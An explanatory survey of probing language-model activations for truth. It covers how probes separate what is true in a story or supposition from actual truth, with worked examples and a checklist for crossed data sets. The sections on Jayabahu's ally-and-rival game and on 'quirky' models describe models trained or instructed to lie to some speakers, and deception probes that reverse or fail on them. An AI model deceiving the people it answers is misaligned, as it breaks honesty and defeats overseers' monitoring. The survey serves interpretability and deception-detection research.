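# How language models represent what is true in a context and what is actually true

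## What the question is and how truth is read from activations

A language model is a computer program that predicts how text continues. Much of the text people give it makes no claim about the real world, such as when they ask it to continue a novel, reason from a supposition, play a pirate or work out what a confused customer believes. To do this well, a model has to use what is true within the story or supposition while retaining what is actually true. Since about 2022, researchers have found patterns that separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The question is whether those patterns distinguish what is true in a context from what is actually true, and whether that distinction also keeps pretended content out of the model's answers when nobody is pretending.

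The statement "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories but not in the real world, because Holmes never existed. It therefore needs two labels, one for the stories and one for the world. Here, "frame" means the context in which a statement is made: a story, a supposition, an instruction, a role, or a belief that somebody holds. A statement has truth in the frame if it holds by the frame's own standards.

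A character with a mistaken belief adds a third label. Suppose that Paris is the capital of Italy, and that Marco, a schoolboy in this imagined Italy, thinks the capital is Milan.

| Statement | Holds in the supposition | Marco believes it | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Italy is Paris | yes | no | no |
| The capital of Italy is Milan | no | yes | no |
| The capital of Italy is Rome | no | no | yes |

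A model needs all three columns to handle every question about this scene. Marco's belief is also a frame, nested inside the supposition. For the last column, researchers can only study what the model treats as actually true when no frame applies, which may be wrong. We call this the model's own assessment. Using this working notion does not require deciding whether models have beliefs.

*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) gives a well-known philosophical account of the Holmes case. It proposes that talk about fiction often carries an operator, "in such-and-such fiction", which the speaker may leave unspoken. "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is then short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is true. On one version of the analysis, a claim is true in a story if, among the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, it is true in those most like ours.

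This means that more can be true in a story than its text states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example of Holmes's liver. Doyle never mentions it, yet Holmes surely has one in the stories, though they leave open whether it is of average size. A text can also contain sentences that are false in its own story, if the narrator is unreliable. So a model cannot find truth in the frame just by matching a question against the words of the text. Frames can also nest. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) uses the example of a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who brags that he is the best at everything. His claim is true within the boast but a lie in the song around it.

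### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

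vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, including those in the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers this step in detail. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its residual stream contains about 1.3 million numbers for a ten-token sentence.

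Attention in these models only runs backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows the common practice of looking for truth in the activations there. This matters for frames because, if "Holmes lives in Baker Street" comes after three pages of story, the vector at its last token can carry information about those pages as well as about the sentence.

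### How a linear probe works

A model's answers may not show what it treats as true. When the context sets up a frame, the model may answer from within it, and even without a frame, its answers can be less accurate than the information in its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared asking with probing on two older models. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, GPT-J's direct answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, while a classifier that read its activations was right 71.0% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the model answered without any.

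Such a classifier is a probe. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) took up the idea for the truthfulness of language models, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The recipe is simple. A researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). She runs the model on each and saves the vector x at the last token in one chosen layer. The model itself stays unchanged. Then she looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in x, and a constant b, so that

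p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression. A cheaper method takes the average vector of the true statements, subtracts the average vector of the false ones, and uses the difference as w. Either way, w gives a line through the space of activations, the truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. The last step is the one that counts: testing the probe on topics that were not in its training data.

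In an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, two true statements are at (4, 2) and (6, 4), and two false ones are at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones average (2, 2), so the difference of means is w = (3, 1). Putting the boundary halfway between the averages gives b = −13. The scores 3x₁ + x₂ − 13 are then 1 and 9 for the true statements and −7 and −3 for the false ones, so the boundary classifies all four correctly. A statement on a new topic at (5, 1) scores 3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.95 that it is true.

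Logistic regression gives a different line on the same four points. If it runs long enough, it pushes the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides, ending up with the direction (1, 1) and the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 5. This boundary also classifies all four statements correctly, although the two directions are about 27 degrees apart.

The better method depends on whether the goal is to sort true statements from false ones or to find the direction along which the model encodes truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe. Logistic regression was among the most accurate, and difference of means was reasonably accurate. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. But the best boundary for sorting statements need not follow the truth direction. If the statements also vary along a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression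 tilts its boundary to avoid interference from that feature.

Researchers report results as accuracy or as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one below 0.5 means the probe more often ranks false statements above true ones.

### Marks and Tegmark's truth direction

The argument about tilted boundaries comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the starting point for most work on truth directions. Critics had objected that earlier probes might track something that merely correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote sets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, with one template per set. They recorded activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

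In the two larger models, the probes transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the wording alone could explain this accuracy, using a classifier that receives the words but not the activations. On the same transfer, this classifier scores 0.49, against 0.97 for the published probes.

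The recheck also covers probes trained only on "larger than" statements, which transferred badly to "smaller than" statements. They scored 0.07 in the 13-billion model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one. A score of 0.07 is far worse than guessing, so the probe had picked up a systematic pattern but its predictions were reversed. A direction for "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this result, because it matches truth in "larger than" statements and falsehood in "smaller than" statements. Training on both kinds of comparison removes that shortcut. Negated sentences cause a similar problem.

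A probe could also use plausibility as a shortcut, because true sentences are often likely. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was likely or unlikely but stated no facts. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the largest model. They did worse than chance on sets where likely sentences tend to be false. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "Paris is not in". So plausibility alone does not explain what the truth probes detect.

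A good probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, as Liu and colleagues point out. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing how the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find the relevant activations. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, with its label left blank. Then they copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards TRUE. Besides the city's name and the very end of the prompt, the positions that mattered were the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

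Next they added the truth direction at those positions while the model judged Spanish translations. They scaled the direction so that adding it changed the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's verdicts did not change, and 1 means it labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction computed from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false. The logistic-regression direction from the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

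This is good evidence that the model's verdicts depend on something along that direction, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. The difference-of-means direction from merely likely text made a poor truth probe but still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. A single direction may also not be enough to capture truth. In the small models of *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a probe that can use the whole vector outperforms any probe limited to one direction, and its advantage grows with the share of facts that the model cannot produce.

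*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model that learns to predict text would have a truth direction. It reproduces one in a single-layer toy model. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones and false alongside false, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts, and its representations of true and false statements separated along a line only much later. If large models get their truth directions this way, it is unclear whether the direction should follow the real world when the text is a novel, because predicting the next page of a Holmes story depends mostly on what is true in the story.

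### Contrast-consistent search

Logistic regression and difference of means both need labels supplied by people. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS writes out each yes-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other false, and CCS does not need a label for which is which. It records an activation vector for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors, so that the probe cannot simply detect which answer word the text ends with.

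The probe has the same sigmoid form as before. Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" version and p⁻ for its output on the "No" version. Training makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the confidence term penalizes that answer. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With both probabilities at 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result.

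Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A logistic-regression probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a test close to the problem of frames, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to prompt the model to keep answering wrongly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result doesn't establish that the model copied the errors while still representing the truth internally.

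### Whose truth the probe reads

CCS assumes that few features other than truth would satisfy its two conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved this wrong. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, there could be a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two values always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are zero and the probe is optimal. The proof does not show whether training ever finds such probes.

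In practice, CCS can find features other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, process film reviews, and CCS found a direction for whether a review was positive. Then they told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they inserted her opinion, positive or negative at random. The probe now predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the review. They caution that the probe may only have registered whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but the examples before it showed her giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer on company texts, though they differed from the rest only in their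 random starting values.

Predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what many different groups and people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model has only a few such truth-like features, which researchers could list to pick out the model's own. I think Farquhar and colleagues have the stronger argument. Stories also fit the CCS loss nearly as well as the truth does, except on questions they leave open, like the size of Holmes's liver. In the Holmes stories, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true and its negation is false, which is all that CCS requires.

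The usual labels do not solve the problem either. Marks and Tegmark admit that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Nor can these statements separate truth from what is true within a frame, such as a story, because they appear without one. When "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" appears by itself, it is true, nearly everyone believes it, and no story contradicts it. A probe that reads any one of these properties would get the same score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, likewise warn that a probe may pick up what a person in the text would believe.

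The invented example from earlier shows how this can go wrong. Both probes classified all four training statements correctly. Suppose a sentence from a story, true in the story but false in fact, is at (2, 4). The difference-of-means probe gives it a score of 6 + 4 − 13 = −3 and classifies it as false. The logistic-regression probe classifies it as true, because 2 + 4 is more than 5. Nothing in the training data favours either classification, and adding more plain facts about cities would not necessarily help. Finding out which kind of truth a probe follows requires statements that are true in one sense and false in the other.

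## Data sets that pull the two kinds of truth apart

Plain statements of fact don't help to show which kind of truth a probe follows. If a researcher relabelled them by whether they hold in a realistic novel that changes none of these facts, every label would stay the same, and so would the fitted probe.

Conflict items, which are statements whose truth in the frame differs from their actual truth, help separate the two kinds of truth. A crossed data set has enough conflict items for the two kinds of truth to vary independently.

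### The four cells and their arithmetic

A simple way to build a data set that separates the two kinds of truth is to put the same statements in two contexts, one that departs from the facts and one that keeps to them. In this example, the contexts are two novels, and the statements are about the number of moons.

| Frame | Statement | True in the frame | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel where the Earth has one moon | The Earth has one moon | yes | yes |
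| A novel where the Earth has one moon | The Earth has two moons | no | no |
| A novel where the Earth has two moons | The Earth has two moons | yes | no |
| A novel where the Earth has two moons | The Earth has one moon | no | yes |

Both rows under the two-moon novel are conflict items. Each statement is true in one novel and false in the other, so a probe can't predict from the statement alone whether it is true in a given novel. The same four-cell design also works for statements that people of a past era wrongly believed, or for stories in which a character has missed something the reader saw.

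The share of conflict items, p, determines how well the data can separate the two labels. Write each label as +1 for true and −1 for false, and suppose each is true half the time. The product of the two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they conflict, so their correlation is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If the labels for truth in context and actual truth differ on a fraction p of the statements, a probe that classifies truth in context perfectly will also classify actual truth correctly on the remaining 1 − p.

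| Share of conflict items | Correlation of the labels | Accuracy of a perfect frame probe against actual truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the story and the world conflict on 5% of items, a probe that tracks only what is true in the story (a frame probe) still detects actual truth with 95% accuracy. AUROC can be even higher. When a fraction p of items conflict, a perfect frame probe that outputs only yes or no has an AUROC of 1 − p against actual truth. One with graded scores can also rank items within the story-true and story-false groups, so its AUROC can be anywhere from (1 − p)² to 1 − p². At p = 0.1, that is 0.81 to 0.99.

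Training data should therefore have p near 0.5, where knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. A data set made only of conflict items is bad for training because the two labels are always opposite, so a frame probe with its outputs flipped is a truth probe. But it is the best kind for testing, because a perfect truth probe scores 1 on it and a perfect frame probe scores 0.

### Characters who give wrong answers

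Some early criticism of truth probes already used crossed data. Farquhar and colleagues added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice to each film review, so her opinion conflicted with the review's real sentiment about half the time. A probe that followed Alice's opinion perfectly would have been right about the reviews only about half the time.

In an earlier, cruder test, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and a simpler method, which uses the direction along which the activations vary most, did so almost perfectly. Plots of the activations showed two large groups, one for each added word, and a less prominent division by sentiment. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the largest groups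 matched her opinion and the review's sentiment appeared as subgroups. Logistic regression, which was trained on labels for the intended feature, worked well throughout.

These experiments show that an unsupervised probe can follow whatever is most prominent, but not what a supervised probe does when its training labels fit two descriptions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob did. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from 12 data sets and eight base models.

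On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe trained on them could be learning either one. Mallen and colleagues tested the probe on Bob's prompts, using only questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe tracks the correct answers, and 0 would mean that it tracks Bob's answers.

In the middle layers the probes mostly followed the truth, while in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% in a harder test, where probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. In that test, the gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe fitted to Bob's own answers, to 0.87, for a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best transferred probe reached 0.79.

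This is encouraging, but Bob is an unusual frame because the model learned it through training, whereas a model reading a novel has to set up the frame from the text. The training only had to change the answers in Bob's contexts, and it may have left the model's earlier processing of the facts largely alone. Most of the experiments used a light form of training that adds a small adjustment to the weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the average share recovered fell slightly, from 56% to 53%.

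### The ally and the rival

The layer isn't the only choice that can change the verdict. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Every trial also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. This is how one trial looks when the bit is 1:

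| Label | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: what the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The prescribed answer is only a loose counterpart to truth in the frame, because the rival's presence makes a false answer the prescribed one without making it true in any story. The prescribed answer is identical to the true answer on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and is its exact opposite on rival trials.

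A probe fitted on ally trials has two AUROCs on rival trials, one for truth and one for the prescribed answer, and they sum to one for any model and any layer. The two labels are identical on ally trials, so fitting to either gives the same probe and the same scores. The AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. A rival should hear 0 when the bit is 1 and 1 when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a random trial with bit 0 scores above a random trial with bit 1, which is one minus the AUROC for truth. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

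Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it.

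The reversal also occurred without reward training. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B models that were only instructed to mislead rivals, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.015 and 0.019. As in the quirky models, the result depended on depth. In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed the ranking only after about layer 24 of 42.

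The labels alone don't determine whether an ally-fitted probe will reverse. Two other models learned to give rivals the same bit every time, whatever the truth, so they answered falsely on about half the rival trials. Splitting the trials by the true bit distinguishes this pattern from partial deception. These models' ally-fitted probes did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

Fitting a new probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to mislead rivals, keeping the model's weights the same. Refitting the probe on ally trials for each of 14 wordings gave rival AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under a reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080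 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes had classified that wording's held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual check could not have distinguished them.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on trials that state the bit to trials where the model has to infer it, the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, so a refitted probe is the better test of whether the information is present.

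The probe fitted on both roles scored perfectly, but it had about 700 training examples, against about 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu did not compare the two with equal numbers. It also needed labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which nobody has for a model not yet caught doing so.

The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit from a comparison, such as whether one queue is shorter than another. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. For the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was not just copying a word from the prompt. However, that model misled rivals on only 55% of trials, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on inferred bits failed.

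A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma by adding the direction from the two-role probe to its activations, and at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals became truthful. In an instructed model, a direction from a two-role probe changed the rate of truthful answers less than the ally-fitted direction did, even though the two-role probe was better at detecting truth.

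The game's results show that a below-chance score is not enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth. They don't explain every failed deception probe, though. Other researchers had reported average AUROCs of about 0.37 for such probes, and Jayabahu did not test whether aliasing caused those low scores.

### Why the truth is not a simple sum

The two-role probe could not succeed if the model represented only the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, and not the truth. The truth equals the prescribed answer when an ally asks and its opposite when a rival does. This relation is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute from those two inputs alone.

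To see why, write a for the prescribed answer and r for the role, with 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival. A linear probe gives each trial the score ua + vr + b, for some weights u and v and a constant b. The secret bit is 1 in two cases, a = 1 with an ally and a = 0 with a rival. Both scores must be positive:

u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, so u + v + 2b > 0

The bit is 0 in the other two cases, so both of these scores must be negative:

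b < 0 and u + v + b < 0, so u + v + 2b < 0

Because the same quantity cannot be both positive and negative, a linear probe that gets all four cases right must use something else in the activations, either the bit itself or a feature in which the model has already combined the answer and the role. In four of the reward-trained models, the ally-fitted and two-role directions were about 54 to 58 degrees apart at the final layer, so the two-role probe was not just the ally-fitted one with its sign reversed.

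This argument would be weaker if models made every exclusive-or readable as a by-product. A forum post from January 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, examines the suggestion that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their exclusive-or, even with no evident use for it. Its author found the idea absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but ended up agreeing. If this is common, a probe fitted on ally trials has an extra way to go wrong, because it could read either truth or truth flipped by role, and its training data would not favour either. The post also points out that CCS relies on an exclusive-or, since whether "Are cats mammals? No" is correct depends on whether the added word matches the right answer.

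Jayabahu's inferred bit is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that a model which represents two features always represents their combination too. The bit is the exclusive-or of which quantity is larger and whether the rule uses "more" or "fewer". At layers 8 and 16 of Gemma, probes read both features perfectly, but a probe for the bit scored 0.442 and 0.530, about chance.

The moon sentences have the same structure. A statement's truth in the novel is its actual truth, flipped if the novel departs from the facts. In real stories, this rule doesn't hold for every statement. "The Earth has three moons" is false in both novels and in the world, and a novel with a second moon normally still has one Sun. A data set that includes such statements can distinguish a model that represents what the story contains from one that only flips its answers when the story is unrealistic.

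### When the model is wrong about the facts

When a data set separates what is true in the context from what is actually true, the second label can record either the facts or what the model treats as fact, and the model is sometimes wrong. Lu (2026) varied these two separately in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors several times each. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu then kept only the confident judgements. The conflict items are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

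The activations come from the end of the answer, before the model sees the request to judge it. Lu averaged them in each of the four cells and computed two directions:

C = average difference between right and wrong answers, with the model's judgement held fixed

J = average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, with correctness held fixed

Subtracting the average for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, endorsed ones gives exactly C + J. This is the difference-of-means direction from data where the labels agree. The step from right but rejected answers to wrong but endorsed ones is J − C. Multiplying the two gives the gap between their average scores on the probe:

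(J − C)·(J + C) = |J|² − |C|²

A difference-of-means probe trained on agreeing items therefore ranks conflict items, on average, by whichever label moves the activations further. The algebra doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it applies to both truth in the frame and actual truth. If a story moves the activations further than the facts do, the probe's ranking will, on average, follow what is true in the story.

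In Lu's data, the directions usually tracked the model's judgement rather than correctness. After the early layers, the direction fitted to items where judgement and correctness agree mostly ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. A direction fitted to correctness alone, without using the judgements, did the same in all eight tests of transfer between subjects. The J direction transferred between maths and films in every model, while the C direction scored below chance each time.

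Lu selected questions on which a model's answers vary and its judgements are confident, so these figures don't describe its answers in general. But they are some evidence that a probe trained on correct facts may generalise by following the model's own assessment of what is true. Such a probe is close to what researchers want for studying frames, provided they know that it follows the model's assessment. If a model wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a novel in which Sydney is the capital doesn't conflict with the model's assessment.

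### What the wording gives away

A data set that crosses the two kinds of truth well can still fail if the wording reveals the labels. *How High Is 0.6?* includes a wording-only classifier whose score is a baseline for judging a probe. The baseline is near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's data sets, but it is 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" ones. A probe trained and tested within either of those two sets has almost no room to improve on that baseline.

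The floor can also fall below chance. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier scores 0.00, while the 13-billion-parameter model's probe scores 0.07. So wording alone can produce a near-total reversal, without a language model. The floor is high again in a set of role-played conversations that other researchers had used to argue that a model represents its user's age, gender, education and social status. Their probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and the wording classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal the attribute, and stories written to order probably have the same fault.

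A classifier of this kind may miss another problem with frames, which is that a probe could detect repetition instead of truth in the frame. If the novel contains "the Earth has two moons" and the test statement repeats it, a probe could detect the match without representing anything about the story. Statements that follow from the novel without repeating it, such as "two full moons can rise on the same night", help to distinguish truth in the frame from repetition.

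Unusual wording can also make a probe fail. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing their word order or translating them, and trained new probes on each altered set. In all four model families they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable to the model. Sentences about a second moon are also unusual, so a probe may do worse on them because the text is unfamiliar, not because it is fictional. Telling these causes apart requires a comparison with equally unfamiliar sentences from a factual source.

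Varying the templates can also make probes less effective. For one model, Mallen and colleagues found that the probes recovered 63% of the gap on average, but only 41% when the prompts mixed ten or more phrasings. The share rose back to 61% when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. But that question may itself lead the model to judge the statement by real-world facts instead of the context, so a study of stories also needs prompts without it.

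### A checklist for a crossed data set

- Put each statement under frames that make it true and frames that make it false. Aim for conflict items in about half the training data, split evenly between "true only in the frame" and "true only in fact".
- Ask the model about every fact with no frame present. Set aside the facts that it gets wrong or is unsure of, and analyse them separately.
- Include statements that are false both in the frame and in the world, and some that the frame implies without saying.
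- Keep whole topics and whole stories out of the training data, and report the score for each of the four cells. One overall score can hide a complete failure on conflict items.
- Make sure that neither label predicts the answer word. A new answer code on every trial does this.
- Run classifiers on the words of the frame, of the statement and of both together, plus one that only counts the overlap between them.
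- Compare departures from fact with factual text that is equally long and equally surprising to the model.
- When comparing prompts or models, give the results of one frozen probe beside those of refitted ones, at every layer.
- Record what the model actually answered, separately for true and false items, so that a model that always says the same thing doesn't pass for one that follows the frame.
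- Count the conflict items before fitting anything. If the labels agree on 99% of trials, it takes about 2,500 trials to collect 25 conflicts.
- Change the activations and measure the answers before claiming that the model uses what the probe reads.

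## How a truth probe responds to the sentences that come before

The simplest context is one sentence placed just before the one being tested. We call the earlier sentence the premise, Q, and the later one the hypothesis, H. Suppose Q is "New York is in the northern hemisphere" and H is "New York has its shortest day in December". A probe on H could be measuring P(H), the model's own assessment of how likely H is to be true with nothing before it, or P(H given Q), its assessment after taking Q into account.

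Even in the middle of a novel, a probe that reads P(H) would show what the model treats as fact, whereas the output of a probe that reads P(H given Q) also depends on the story.

A model that takes Q into account can either treat Q as true because the text asserts it or rely on its own assessment of Q. Both approaches lead to December here. If the text put New York in the southern hemisphere, the first should lead the model to favour June, while the second should still lead to December.

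### Premises affirmed, denied and scrambled

Schouten and colleagues tested this on Llama2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They used two data sets, SNLI and EntailmentBank. SNLI consists of picture captions. Each prompt contains a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", labeled correct or incorrect, followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet", labeled the same way. The model isn't given the picture, and nothing in its training shows whether either sentence is true of it. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions, including the one about New York. Its premises are facts that the model may well have learned in training, and the hypothesis is either the right answer, which follows from them, or a wrong answer, which contradicts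 them.

Each item came in five versions. The premises could be called correct, called incorrect, replaced by unrelated sentences, replaced by random letters, or left out. One set of probes learned from items without premises, and another from items with the premises called correct. The basic measurement is

premise effect = probability of H after an affirmed premise − probability of H alone

It should be positive when Q supports H and negative when Q contradicts it. Four error scores then measure inconsistency, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

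- E1 is how far a premise of random letters moves the probability of H.
- E2 is how far an unrelated premise moves it.
- E3 is how far a denied premise still moves H in the same direction as the affirmed one. It should be zero if the model trusts what the text asserts.
- E4 is the gap between affirming the premise and denying it. It should be zero if the model goes by its own view of the premise and ignores what the text says about it.

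No probe can score zero on both E3 and E4. Take the New York item with invented numbers. The probe gives "December" a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after the affirmed premise, so the premise effect is 0.30. Now the prompt calls the same premise incorrect:

| Probability of "December" after the denial | E3 | E4 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Denying the premise helps more than affirming it, which makes no sense either way |
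| 0.80 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | The denial changes nothing |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A compromise |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | The premise loses all its force |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 | The denial counts against "December" |

The two errors never add up to less than 1. What matters is which of them is small.

### What the probes followed

These are the results for the most accurate logistic-regression probes on Llama2-7B. The middle columns give the average probability of H.

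| Data and training | H supported: Q affirmed / denied | H contradicted: Q affirmed / denied | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises in training | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, premises in training | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
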